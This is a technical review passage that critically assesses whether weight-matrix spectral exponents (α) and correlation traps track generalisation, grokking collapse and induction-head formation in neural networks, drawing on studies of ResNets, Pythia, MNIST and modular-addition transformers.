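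Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of precision matters. When they recomputed it at each epoch from that epoch's weights, the correlation in the image models became very poor. This version of the free energy depends only on the shape of the spectrum. In the ResNets, therefore, it was mainly the size of the weights that followed the test loss, and a shape measure such as α would not have shown this relationship. Both choices work for the Pythia models, so the objection there is the shared trend rather than the precision.

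The free energy can correlate with test loss even when a network has learned nothing useful. Wilson and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images, so no network could beat guessing on new images. The free energy in one of the network's convolutional layers still tracked the test loss, with a correlation of 0.819, again using a tuned precision. When a network can only guess, its test loss mostly measures how confident its wrong guesses are, and the free energy can evidently track that confidence too. The free energy's absolute level also didn't separate the trained network from the untrained one.

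The results for other layers are mixed. In one ResNet50, the correlation was above 0.9 in every layer, as a trend shared by the whole network would produce. In the Pythia models, the attention matrices that Wilson and colleagues label QueryKey were less consistent than the dense layers. In the largest model, the free energy of most of these matrices rose as the model improved, giving a strong correlation of the wrong sign. The score is therefore least reliable in the attention matrices, where an induction head would form.

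Wilson and colleagues also compared finished language models of different sizes, but they used too few models for the correlations they found to be statistically significant. They used six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and six Qwen3.5 models, from 2 billion to 397 billion. The correlation with accuracy was −0.66 for Pythia on LAMBADA and −0.77 for Qwen3.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. With six models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.89 or stronger to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Six models in random order would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.77, in either direction, about one time in ten, and at least as strong as 0.66 about one time in six.

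In families like these, larger models nearly always score higher, so the number of parameters alone would probably have a correlation close to 1 with the score. Wilson and colleagues also point out that the variant of the free energy for language models isn't strictly comparable between models whose final layers receive signals of different sizes. These comparisons therefore add little to the evidence from single runs.

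### Is α = 2 the ideal value?

HTSR's most specific claim is that the best layers have α close to 2, while layers with α well above 2 have learned too little and layers with α below 2 have overfitted. The value 2 comes from observation, and SETOL, the theory by Martin and Hinrichs, tries to explain it with statistical mechanics. Martin extends the explanation with renormalization-group ideas, which physicists use to describe a system by repeatedly discarding fine detail and checking what stays the same.

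SETOL approximates a model's accuracy as a product of contributions from its layers. It treats each trained layer as a teacher and considers all the student layers that could reproduce its outputs. After several approximations, each layer's contribution depends only on its spectrum. The theory then scales the eigenvalues so that their mean is 1 and keeps the largest ones, with the cutoff chosen so that their product is 1. Martin calls this the trace-log condition, because the logarithms of the kept eigenvalues then add up to zero.

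Martin lists the condition as something SETOL derives. But the derivation assumes that replacing the full layer with its tail preserves volume near the best state of learning. Preserving volume here means a product of 1, so the assumption already contains most of the condition.

Nothing in the condition singles out an exponent of 2. For that, Martin looks at how the sum of the eigenvalues, which he calls the spectral energy, divides among different sizes of eigenvalue. Split the tail into bands, each running from some value Λ to 2Λ. If the density is Cλ^(-α), a band contributes

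∫ λ · Cλ^(-α) dλ (from Λ to 2Λ),

and each band contributes 2^(2−α) times as much as the one below it. At α = 3 this factor is a half, so the largest eigenvalues matter less and less. At α = 1.5 it is about 1.4, so they dominate. At α = 2 it is 1, and every band contributes the same.

The arithmetic is exact for a pure power law, but it doesn't show that equal contributions make a layer generalise well. The balance point also depends on which quantity is summed. Summing squared eigenvalues gives balance at α = 3, as Martin notes, and summing singular values gives it at 1.5. He uses the eigenvalues themselves because their mean is the first term in an expansion of SETOL's formula for layer quality, and he drops the later terms. If the squared eigenvalues mattered more, the same reasoning would make 3 the ideal value.

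A pure power law with α of 2 or less has no finite mean, so a few of the largest values can make up much of the total, however many values there are. Martin infers that the spectral energy of a layer with α below 2 may depend on chance features of the particular training sample, which would make the layer generalise badly.

α describes how uneven the eigenvalues are within one matrix, but the argument depends on the total varying between training runs. If every run produced the same very uneven spectrum, α could be 1.5 and the total would not vary. Measuring how much it varies would require training with several seeds.

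| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| A layer's contribution to accuracy depends only on its spectrum | Derived, using strong approximations |
| The scaled eigenvalues in the tail have a product of 1 | Follows from assuming that volume is preserved |
| Every band contributes equally at α = 2 | Exact for a pure power law |
| Equal contributions give the best generalisation | Assumed, with some support from observation |
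| The trace-log condition and the power-law fit select the same tail at α = 2 | Observed approximately, with no proof |

Martin checks the last of these steps on 30 small digit-recognition networks, with five seeds at each of six learning rates. In the five networks with the highest learning rate, the first layer's α averaged 2.004. In these layers, the tails given by the two rules differed in size by at most 13 eigenvalues, and in the example he gives, both tails had about 160. This is fairly close, although the difference can be as large as 50 in other models.

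The same five layers fail the test of equal contributions. The four bands contributed 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80 times their average, so the top band contributed more than twice as much as any other. Martin suggests random variation, the finite largest eigenvalue or a departure from the power law as possible reasons. A fitted α of 2 therefore did not guarantee the equal contributions that are supposed to make 2 special. These checks also compare properties of the spectrum with each other, not with test accuracy.

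Martin extends the claim from single layers to whole models by averaging α over the layers. A model with one layer at 1.5 and another at 2.5 counts as balanced, even though by the original rule the first layer has overfitted and the second has learned too little. The extension makes the claim harder to refute, because a model can satisfy it even if none of its layers is near 2.

Outside these experiments the evidence is mixed. The best-known support comes from a grokking run in which α fell below 2 after test accuracy had started to drop. However, two of AlexNet's layers have exponents much closer to 2 than that of the final layer of ResNet50, a far more accurate model. In the largest of the translation models described earlier, α moved away from 2 between epochs 50 and 200 while validation loss improved. There is reason to treat a very large α as a warning that a layer has barely trained,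 but much less reason to prefer a layer at 2.0 to one at 2.8.

### Using α to guide training

If α measures how well trained a layer is, a training method should be able to make use of it. TempBalance does so by giving larger learning rates to layers with larger α. It only compares layers with each other, so its success doesn't depend on whether 2 is the ideal value. To credit α in particular, one would have to show that the same spread of learning rates helps less when the rates are assigned by a simpler property, such as a layer's depth or the size of its weights.

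Martin's WW-PGD relies on the ideal value more directly. It adjusts each update after the ordinary optimiser has proposed it. It chooses a tail halfway between the one selected by the power-law fit and the one selected by the trace-log condition, then changes the weights slightly to move the tail's exponent towards α = 2 and the product of its eigenvalues towards 1. Martin wants these corrections to stay small so that training still changes the weights mainly to reduce the loss.

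He also wants to remove the part of an update that rotates the tail's directions without changing its eigenvalues, because he considers these rotations redundant. That looks risky, because the mathematical skill that OLMo 2 models gained in the experiments by Borodin and colleagues lay in the directions, not the singular values. An optimiser that removed all such rotations could remove most of what the model was learning.

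Even if good training usually lowers α, lowering it by other means may not improve the model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) provides a test of this, although the study wasn't designed to control α. Transformers usually contain LayerNorm, a step that rescales the signals at each position to a standard mean and spread. Verma replaced it with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), an S-shaped function with a learned slope that flattens large signals. He trained language models of five sizes with each design for 5,000 steps and fitted α to the finished models with WeightWatcher.

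The table shows the models trained on the largest dataset, 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Parameters | Mean α with LayerNorm | Mean α with DyT | Change in validation loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 4.18 | 2.76 | 18.8% worse |
| 124 million | 4.27 | 3.25 | 12.8% worse |
| 354 million | 4.14 | 3.71 | 13.4% worse |
| 1.3 billion | 5.24 | 4.59 | 10.4% worse |
| 3.78 billion | 5.44 | 4.04 | 27.9% worse |

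At every size, the model with the lower α performed worse. At the largest size, 92.2 per cent of that model's layers had α below 6, which Verma counts as the power-law range, compared with 63.6 per cent for the LayerNorm model. Anyone choosing between the two by their spectra would have picked the lower-α model, but its loss was 27.9 per cent higher and its accuracy on LAMBADA was 0.40 per cent, against 3.27 per cent for the LayerNorm model.

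Verma also trained the same models on only 1 million tokens. With this smaller dataset, DyT helped the two smallest models, because its flattening limits how much a network can memorise, and slightly harmed the other three. Across both datasets, the model with the lower α had the lower loss in only three of the ten comparisons between the designs. In one of those three, the exponents were nearly equal, at 6.02 and 6.05.

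According to Verma, DyT imposes structure on the weights by limiting the signals, whereas in ordinary training the structure emerges as the network learns. One can't tell from α which of these happened. The full-batch experiments by Kothapalli and colleagues also suggest this, because the choice of learning rate could produce a heavy tail.

The result is limited because the spectra come from a single seed, although the losses are averages over three. After correction for the number of comparisons, the 27.9 per cent difference narrowly misses significance (p = 0.078), though the 18.8 per cent difference in the smallest model is significant (p = 0.020). At the smallest model size, only 65.3 per cent of the DyT model's layers had α below 6. A mean α of 2.76 is barely possible if the other third of the layers are at 6 or above, so the mean probably leaves out layers where the fit failed.

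All the models were also far from fully trained, with fewer than two tokens per parameter, when about 20 is the usual recommendation. But α is supposed to show how well trained a network is at the time it is measured, so it was wrong at 5,000 steps even if the DyT models would have caught up with more training, as a defender of HTSR could argue. When Verma doubled the steps for a 64-million-parameter model that combined DyT with a modified form of attention, its loss did catch up with that of the standard design.

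The same data also contain the best evidence in favour of α. With design and size held fixed, the mean α was lower on the larger dataset in all ten comparisons. In the smallest LayerNorm model, training on 118 million tokens instead of 1 million lowered the mean α from 5.37 to 4.18 and validation loss from 9.38 to 3.63. Both versions had 5,000 updates, so the number of training steps can't explain the difference.

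The model trained on 1 million tokens had memorised its text, with a training loss of 0.12. It was badly overfitted, so according to the α = 2 theory its exponents should have been below 2. Their average was 5.37, which under the theory would indicate too little learning.

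## What happens to the exponents when a small network suddenly generalises?

In most training runs, α and the loss fall together, so it is hard to tell whether α reflects only how well the network fits its training data or the solution it has learned. Grokking partly separates these two explanations, because the network replaces a memorised solution with a more general one long after training accuracy has become perfect. Most of the fall in α should be over by then if α reflects only the fit, but α should change along with the solution if it reflects the solution itself.

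Some networks that learn to generalise later lose that ability if training continues long enough, even though their training accuracy stays perfect. This helps test whether α tracks generalisation or only training time, because a measure of training time should keep moving in the same direction when generalisation reverses. α kept falling in one such network and reversed in another.

The weights keep changing even when training accuracy is perfect. Some may grow very large, and weight decay may remove what is left of the random starting values. Either can change the spectrum, so an analysis of the exponents also has to consider weight size.

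### Ten million steps on a thousand digits

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a small image network for 10 million steps, far longer than in earlier grokking experiments. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, extended the analysis and added a transformer that learns modular addition.

The image network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 units and 10 outputs. It was trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its weights started at eight times their usual size. With 200 images per batch, 10 million steps are two million passes through the training set. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, and the main run used no weight decay.

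Training accuracy became perfect between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1 million, and fell to about 50 per cent by 10 million. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse "anti-grokking". They describe it as a return to chance, but random guessing among ten digits would give only 10 per cent.

| Layer | α before grokking (100,000 steps) | α at peak test accuracy (1 million) | α after the collapse (10 million) |
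|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Second | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Average | 4.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |

The average leaves out the output layer, which has only ten eigenvalues. The values come from runs with various seeds, but Prakash and Martin don't say how many.

An α of 0.9 is strange because the standard formula adds a positive number to 1. WeightWatcher can also set an upper limit on the eigenvalues it fits, which may explain the result, since such a fit can give an α below 1. The exact value therefore means little, but the drop from 3.6 is far larger than the spread between runs.

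### Which comes first?

Prakash and Martin report that α drops sharply as the network groks, between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. But their accuracy curves show the network finishing memorising its training images during that period, and test accuracy rising only afterwards. If the dates are right, the steepest fall in α comes before generalisation. The table supports this, since the second layer's α was already 2.9 at 100,000 steps, well below the 5 or more that Prakash and Martin associate with random-like layers.

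The average α fell further, from 4.0 to 2.9, while test accuracy rose. Most of this drop came from the first layer, and the second layer's drop of 0.6 is smaller than its initial spread of 0.7. This part of training has nine times as many steps as everything before it, so a slow drift could have lowered α by the same amount. Showing that α and test accuracy moved together would require closely spaced checkpoints.

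*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks how evenly variation is spread across the directions of a network's internal representations. It suggests that when this evenness falls to a certain threshold, the weight spectrum changes from a mostly random bulk to a bulk with a power-law tail. If correct, this hypothesis would support a connection, but the study doesn't test it, and its runs end at 50,000 steps, long before a late collapse like the one on MNIST.

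Prakash and Martin also write that α averages about 2 at peak accuracy, the value that HTSR considers ideal. But the average in their table is 2.9, which exceeds 2 by more than four times the reported spread. Elsewhere they say that α reaches 2 only late in training, when test accuracy is already declining. The network's α is 0.9 away from the ideal value both at peak accuracy (2.9) and after the collapse (1.1).

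Two other runs show that a network can generalise well with α near 2 or above it. When the starting weights were scaled by four instead of eight, α averaged 2.68 while the network generalised best. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed high, and α settled around 2.

It is also unclear whether α gives advance warning of the collapse. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that the fall below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the drop in test accuracy. In 2026, they wrote that the fall came just after the drop, though they still called α an early warning. The tabulated values are from 1 million and 10 million steps, which are too far apart to show which came first.

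### A reversal in modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7 when the modulus is 113. Prakash and Martin trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads on this task. Training accuracy was perfect in all three stages, while average test accuracy rose from 40 per cent to 97 and then fell to 68.

| Matrix | α before grokking | α at peak | α after the collapse |
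|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (turns tokens into vectors) | 2.81 | 1.92 | 3.57 |
| Query | 4.04 | 2.86 | 3.17 |
| Key | 3.99 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| Value | 4.66 | 1.56 | 3.87 |
| Attention output | 3.85 | 1.57 | 4.04 |
| MLP, first layer | 4.99 | 1.71 | 4.74 |
| MLP, second layer | 5.22 | 2.17 | 5.03 |
| Unembedding (turns vectors into answers) | 3.27 | 2.37 | 3.53 |
| Mean | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |

Here the mean exponent at peak accuracy is close to 2. But four of the eight matrices have exponents below 2, which is a sign of overfitting under HTSR, even though the network is generalising best at that point. After the collapse, every matrix has an exponent above 3, although Prakash and Martin write that selected layers are below 2 at that stage.

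The mean α after the collapse is also almost the same as before grokking, so in this network α can't distinguish a model that hasn't yet generalised from one that no longer does. The 2025 paper claimed that α alone could identify all three stages, but it covered only MNIST.

Prakash and Martin warn that these fits are unreliable. The whole embedding spectrum resembles a power law, so the cutoff has no obvious location. At peak accuracy, many matrices have only one or a few very large eigenvalues instead of a full tail. After the collapse, some spectra have several peaks or too many eigenvalues near zero. Each matrix also has at most 128 eigenvalues, so the fits would be uncertain even without these problems.

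Modular addition is a useful task to study because researchers know what algorithm to look for. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking on this task involves circuits that represent numbers as waves, as *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) recounts. The network can then add numbers by combining waves of a few frequencies. To look for these waves, Prakash and Martin decomposed the embedding matrix into all possible frequencies.

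In the analysed run, the same three frequencies were the strongest at every stage. Their published values add up to 28 per cent of the embedding's energy (its squared size) before grokking, 89 per cent at the peak and 12 per cent after the collapse. An even distribution would give them about 5 per cent. The wave structure was therefore partly present before the network generalised well, and the collapse diluted it instead of replacing it with other frequencies.

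The embedding's α moves with this concentration, falling from 2.81 to 1.92 and then rising to 3.57. This is the best evidence in these experiments that α responds to the learned algorithm. The mechanism is plausible, because three frequencies need only about six directions (a sine and a cosine for each), and concentrating the embedding in them makes a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest. But any other rule that used six strong directions could have the same effect, and test accuracy rose and fell at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether α tracks the algorithm or generalisation.

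### Correlation traps

Since α fell in one collapse and rose in the other, it is a poor general signal of collapse. In 2025, Prakash and Martin treated it as their main measure. By February 2026, they had made it secondary to correlation traps, which appeared in both collapses. WeightWatcher looks for these traps in four steps:

1. Randomly shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
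3. Fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to their bulk.
4. Count the eigenvalues that exceed the upper edge of the bulk by more than chance would explain.

An outlier that remains after the shuffling must come from the values of the weights, not their arrangement. For example, a few weights may be much larger than the rest, or the average weight may have moved away from zero. The name "correlation trap" is misleading because the shuffling removes the correlations.

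A single large weight can be enough. Suppose that the other weights in an N × M matrix are random with standard deviation σ. By the BBP transition, one weight produces an outlier once its size exceeds about

σ(NM)^(1/4).

The MNIST network's first layer has 200 × 784 weights with an initial standard deviation of about 0.165, so the threshold is about 3.3. After the collapse, this layer contained weights of −14.78 and 5.67. If the other weights still had their initial spread, the weight of −14.78 would by itself create an eigenvalue about five times the upper edge of the bulk.

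When training without weight decay, Prakash and Martin found no traps before grokking or at peak accuracy. After the collapse, they found an average of 7.5 traps in the first layer and one in the second. In the modular-addition network, every matrix went from zero traps to between three and seven.

The traps are not a perfect signal either. The 2025 paper's table lists one trap in each MNIST layer already at peak accuracy, but the 2026 version changes only these entries, to zero. Neither paper explains the difference, though another table in the 2025 paper also gives zero for the first layer. With weight decay, the MNIST network ended with two traps in the first layer and one in the second, though its test accuracy had fallen only slightly.

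In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) accept that some traps are harmless. To identify the harmful ones, they remove a trap, feed random inputs to the model and measure how much its outputs change. They also found traps during a late collapse in a GPT-2-style transformer that had learned to combine pairs of facts. These traps appeared around when test loss was lowest.

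They argue that traps don't just reflect the size of the weights, because changing the overall scale of a network left the pattern of trap counts intact. That rules out uniform growth as the cause, since it would move the edge of the bulk and the outliers by the same factor. But a few weights growing much faster than the others could still explain the traps, and this appears to have happened in the MNIST network.

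Traps can also distort α. Suppose a layer has 20 tail eigenvalues and α = 3, so the logarithms in the standard formula add up to 10. Nine new eigenvalues at ten times the cutoff would raise the sum to 30.7 and lower α to 1 + 29/30.7 ≈ 1.9. A few very large weights could therefore push α below 2 even if the rest of the tail stayed the same. The effect may go the other way if the cutoff moves, and Prakash and Martin attribute the rise in α on modular addition partly to the tail shrinking when traps appear. So the fall of α below 2 on MNIST does not independently confirm the evidence from traps.

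The digit images may link the late changes to memorisation. The strongest input direction of the first layer looked like noise before grokking, a smooth ring at peak accuracy and an 8 after the collapse. Prakash and Martin interpret the 8 as a memorised prototype. But it comes from the original matrix, whereas traps are defined by the shuffled matrix, where the pixels are no longer in order. The 8 and the traps appeared at the same stage, but this doesn't show that the traps encode the digit.

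They compared these signals with four existing measures, including one called local circuit complexity, which stayed nearly flat as test accuracy collapsed. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the local learning coefficient. It sets 10 per cent of the weights to zero and adds up how much the predicted probabilities change over the training examples:

Σ_x Σ_j p_j(x) ln[p_j(x)/p′_j(x)],

where p_j(x) is the probability of answer j for example x in the original network, and p′_j(x) is the probability after the weights have been removed. This measures how sensitive the network is to one particular kind of damage, not how the volume of good solutions shrinks around the trained weights. A flat curve here therefore says nothing about what the learning coefficient did.

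### Heavy tails long before the collapse

Verma found a different order of events in a transformer with four layers, eight heads per layer and about 820,000 parameters. The task was addition modulo 97, with half of the 9,409 possible sums used for training and the other half for testing. Unlike the main MNIST run, this one used strong weight decay (1.0). Training lasted 20,000 epochs with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 512.

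In the run that Verma analysed with WeightWatcher, the median α across layers fell from 2.07 at the first checkpoint to 1.39 by epoch 500, around the onset of grokking. It then stayed at or below about 1.5 until the end of the run. Test accuracy collapsed to 46 per cent in the last of five stages, between epochs 15,000 and 20,000. An alarm set at α = 2 would have gone off more than 14,000 epochs before the collapse.

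Verma concludes that heavy tails form as grokking begins, and calls the similarity to the earlier collapse "a partial parallel rather than a reproduction". This timing is uncertain because Verma describes the first checkpoint as initialisation, but a table for the same 11 checkpoints starts at epoch 100. Its exponent of 2.07 would also be unusually low for an untrained network. Much of the tail had probably formed by epoch 100, and there are no measurements between then and epoch 500.

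The α values come from one seed, although Verma mentions coarser measurements from three seeds that show a similar early fall. The collapse doesn't always happen. Of 20 long runs across four levels of weight decay, 16 kept generalising to the end. These included all five runs with the weakest weight decay (0.1), but only three of the five at the strength used in the main run. In the MNIST network, by contrast, adding a little weight decay made the collapse milder.

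The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other's measurements. Verma's result does contradict the idea that an α below 2 generally means a network is overfitting, because this network generalised well for thousands of epochs with α near 1.5.

### Algorithm, generalisation or weight size?

On MNIST, α doesn't track generalisation. It fell while test accuracy rose and kept falling while test accuracy dropped. In Verma's run, α barely responded to the collapse in test accuracy. α reversed along with test accuracy only in Prakash and Martin's modular-addition network, and they trust those fits least.

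The overall size of the weights doesn't explain α either. In the MNIST run without weight decay, the weights grew throughout training. In Verma's run, their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) shrank from 55 towards about 28. α could fall in both runs because it doesn't depend on the weights' overall size.

Uneven growth and decay are more plausible explanations. Without weight decay, a few weights can become extreme and stretch the top of the spectrum, as seems to have happened late in the MNIST run. Weight decay could spread the spectrum from below by removing the random starting values. With AdamW, each step multiplies the existing weights by

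1 − learning rate × weight decay.

In Verma's run this factor is 0.999. If an epoch is a full pass through the training examples, it has about ten steps, so the starting values would shrink to about 37 per cent of their original size by epoch 100 and less than 1 per cent by epoch 500. α fell from 2.07 to 1.39 between those epochs. The same calculation gives less than 1 per cent after a million steps for the MNIST run with weight decay, where α settled around 2. New updates also add noise, so the decay of the starting values can't fully explain the fall in α, but it would lower α even if the network had already finished learning its algorithm.

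The learned algorithm probably contributes too, since it uses only a few frequencies, which makes the embedding's spectrum more uneven. But no experiment here changes the algorithm while keeping weight growth and decay the same. Training on random labels would be a useful control, because there would be no general rule to learn. Verma trained 15 such networks to check a measure of attention, but reports no exponents for them.

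## Can a change in an exponent show that a particular mechanism has formed?

A change in an exponent might show that a particular mechanism has formed, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this. Although the value of α alone can't identify a mechanism, a change in α could still be good evidence if it regularly accompanied the formation of one mechanism and not training in general. The closest published study tracked a different property of attention heads while induction formed, and found that the weights changed together with the behaviour, not before it.

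### What would count as evidence

Suppose α falls in one head. Four things would make this convincing evidence that an induction head has formed:

- The fall happens while that head is starting to perform induction.
- It occurs only in that head's QK matrix, or is clearly larger there than in other heads.
- No such fall occurs in similar training runs where an induction head can't form.
- It adds something to what the loss curve already shows.

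The last condition is hard to meet because researchers can already learn a lot about induction heads from the loss curve. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) recounts that Olsson and colleagues introduced the idea of an induction head in 2022 and found that, in small language models, these heads appeared at the same time as a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in in-context learning (using earlier text to predict later text). If a model's average α also fell at that point, the bump would still be the simpler signal. The loss is one number for the whole model, but researchers can compute α for every matrix, so α would be useful mainly if it could show which head had changed.

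### When induction heads form

Researchers usually determine when an induction head forms from its attention, not its weights. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a typical score. The model reads a sequence that repeats itself, and the score is the average attention that a head pays to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Computing the score at every checkpoint gives each head a formation window, the interval in which its score rises.

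*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appear in all of them at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion of about 300 billion training tokens. Their induction scores rise sharply and then level off or decline slightly. Function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, appear much later, at around step 16,000, and strengthen gradually until the end of training. If α responds to particular mechanisms, it should therefore change at different times in the two kinds of head.

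The timing of a fall in α is weak evidence on its own that a particular mechanism has formed. Heavy tails are forming across the whole network around step 1,000, so a fall in α at that point would be unsurprising in any head.

The public checkpoints also make precise timing difficult, because they jump from step 512 to step 1,000 and are 1,000 steps apart after that. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found this too coarse to follow the transition, so it retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000. In that run, the induction score rose only in the heads that became induction heads. The other heads stayed inactive, and they are a useful comparison group because they went through the same training.

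The mechanism may also have no definite starting point. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler mechanism that induction heads rely on, a head that copies the preceding token. The usual kind of attention, softmax, makes a head's attention to all positions add up to one. With softmax, the preferred pattern jumped from attending almost evenly to copying when the training set reached about 300 sequences, and the loss dropped. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the copying pattern strengthened gradually. The theory concerns the amount of training data, not the number of steps, so it doesn't predict when a head will form during a run.

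### What the eigenvalues leave out

Rotating a matrix's directions changes what it does but not its α. If R and T are rotations and W′ = RWT, then W′ᵀW′ = Tᵀ(WᵀW)T, which has the same eigenvalues as WᵀW and therefore the same α.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, applied this idea to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an older language model, by keeping the singular values of each head's QK matrix M and randomising the directions. M can be split into a symmetric part, which stays the same when queries and keys swap places, and an antisymmetric part A, which changes sign. The ratio of their overall sizes, ‖A‖/‖M‖, is 0 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.71 for random directions. On this ratio or a related measure, 141 of the 144 heads differed clearly from their randomised versions. α would be the same for a head and its randomised versions, so it can't reflect these differences.

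The symmetry of M is also related to what a head does. Heads that attend to the previous token tend to have a large antisymmetric part (a correlation of 0.47), and induction heads tend to have a small one (−0.50). Li had predicted the opposite for induction heads. Their antisymmetric part is probably small because they compare the same kind of information on both sides. An earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, and the induction head matches the current token with these copies.

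Induction therefore depends on how two layers fit together. Suppose that the earlier head reads direction b and writes along direction a with strength t, so its output matrix is B = t·abᵀ. Suppose also that the induction head's QK matrix is M = s·uvᵀ, which looks for direction v in earlier positions. All four directions have length 1. Together, the heads compute

MB = st(v·a)·ubᵀ.

If v and a are the same direction, the combined strength is st. If they are perpendicular, it is zero, because the second head reads from a direction in which the first writes nothing. In both cases the only nonzero eigenvalue is s² for MᵀM and t² for BᵀB. The two heads could therefore align during training and start to perform induction without any change in either spectrum.

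Finding this alignment requires comparing heads directly. Li measured how strongly each earlier head's output overlaps with the input an induction head responds to. In GPT-2 small, the same previous-token head ranked first for all three induction heads tested, out of 60 or 72 earlier heads depending on the induction head. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, one previous-token head again ranked first for all three, out of as many as 176 earlier heads.

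The QK matrix is at least a better choice than the separate query and key matrices, because those can change together without changing what the head does. For example, multiplying one row of the query matrix by 10 and dividing the corresponding row of the key matrix by 10 can make one query eigenvalue 100 times larger while every match stays the same.

Pythia complicates this further because it uses rotary position encoding (RoPE) in a quarter of each head's dimensions. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Scaling a pair up in the queries and down by the same factor in the keys still leaves the attention scores unchanged, so the separate matrices remain ambiguous. The product no longer fully describes how a head attends either, since two heads with the same QK matrix can treat distant tokens differently. Part of the product may also have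 no effect, because LayerNorm in these models subtracts the average from each vector, which removes the only input that some of M might respond to. Li removes that part of M before analysing the matrix.

Even the distribution of a head's attention patterns doesn't determine the spectrum of its QK product. Lavie and colleagues compared two untrained heads, one with a fused QK matrix and one with separate query and key matrices. If the token vectors have many more dimensions than the sequence has tokens, both heads have the same distribution of attention patterns, but their QK products are distributed differently.

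α could still be a signal if a mechanism usually changes the spectrum when it forms, though the change alone wouldn't identify the mechanism. Measurements would have to show that such changes usually occur, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee them.

### How far one new direction moves α

In the simplest case, a new mechanism adds one large eigenvalue to an existing tail. Take a tail of 100 eigenvalues with α = 3. By the standard formula, their logarithms, measured from the cutoff, add up to 100/(3 − 1) = 50. A new eigenvalue at 20 times the cutoff adds ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so

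α = 1 + 101/53.0 ≈ 2.91.

The change of 0.09 is less than half the textbook standard error of 0.2. The table gives the same calculation for a tail of 32 eigenvalues, half of those in a single head of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and for a tail of 384, half of those in the fused attention block.

| Eigenvalues in the tail | α after adding one | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
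| 32 | 2.74 | −0.26 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.91 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| 384 | 2.97 | −0.03 | 0.10 |

The effect of one new eigenvalue on α shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of eigenvalues, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number. Larger matrices therefore give more precise exponents but make a single new direction harder to detect. With 100 eigenvalues, it would take six new eigenvalues of this size, or one about 500,000 times the cutoff, to move α by two standard errors.

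The textbook error may be too large for comparing successive checkpoints of the same matrix, because most eigenvalues barely move between them. A shift of 0.09 in α might then stand out from the usual variation between checkpoints, but it would also have to be distinguished from the much larger general fall in α early in training.

A new eigenvalue can also raise α. The average logarithm in this tail is 0.5, so adding any eigenvalue less than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the cutoff lowers the average and raises α.

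An induction head probably needs more than one direction, since it has to tell thousands of tokens apart. This could change α by more, but would not necessarily lower it. Suppose a head matches tokens using 64 perpendicular directions and treats them all equally. Its QK matrix then has 64 equal eigenvalues and no tail. As a head approached this arrangement, its α would rise even though it was getting better at induction.

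The outcome is different if the mechanism itself needs directions of very unequal strength. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) studies a theoretical attention head whose target matrix has eigenvalues that fall with rank i as i^(-γ), where γ is greater than 1/2. The head learns the strongest directions first, which appear as isolated outliers, and in some regimes its learned spectrum develops a power-law tail. Squaring the target's eigenvalues puts them on the scale used for α and gives

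α = 1 + 1/(2γ),

which is below 2. The exponent can thus reflect what a head has to learn. But a target with a different function and the same γ would give the same exponent.

### A signature that appears with the behaviour

Li also followed every head in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, over 22 public checkpoints each. The study is close to the experiment needed to answer this question for α, but it uses a different kind of eigenvalue.

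α uses the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which are never negative. M also has eigenvalues of its own, the numbers z for which Mv = zv for some vector v. Because M isn't symmetric, these can be complex, which means that M turns some vectors as well as stretching them. Li's main measure is

D = Σ|Im z| / Σ|z|,

where Im z is the imaginary part of z. D is 0 if all the eigenvalues are real and about 0.61 for an untrained head. A second measure, the phase share, describes how much of a head's rotary component depends on whether another token comes before or after. It starts at 0.50. Both measures depend on directions that α ignores.

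| Tokens seen | Behaviour | Spectral measures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 billion | No previous-token or induction heads | All heads at the random baseline |
| 1–4 billion | Previous-token attention forms, and induction follows | The previous-token head's phase share rises from the lowest 4% of heads to the top 10% |
| 4–300 billion | The heads have already formed | The median D falls from 0.61 to 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other |

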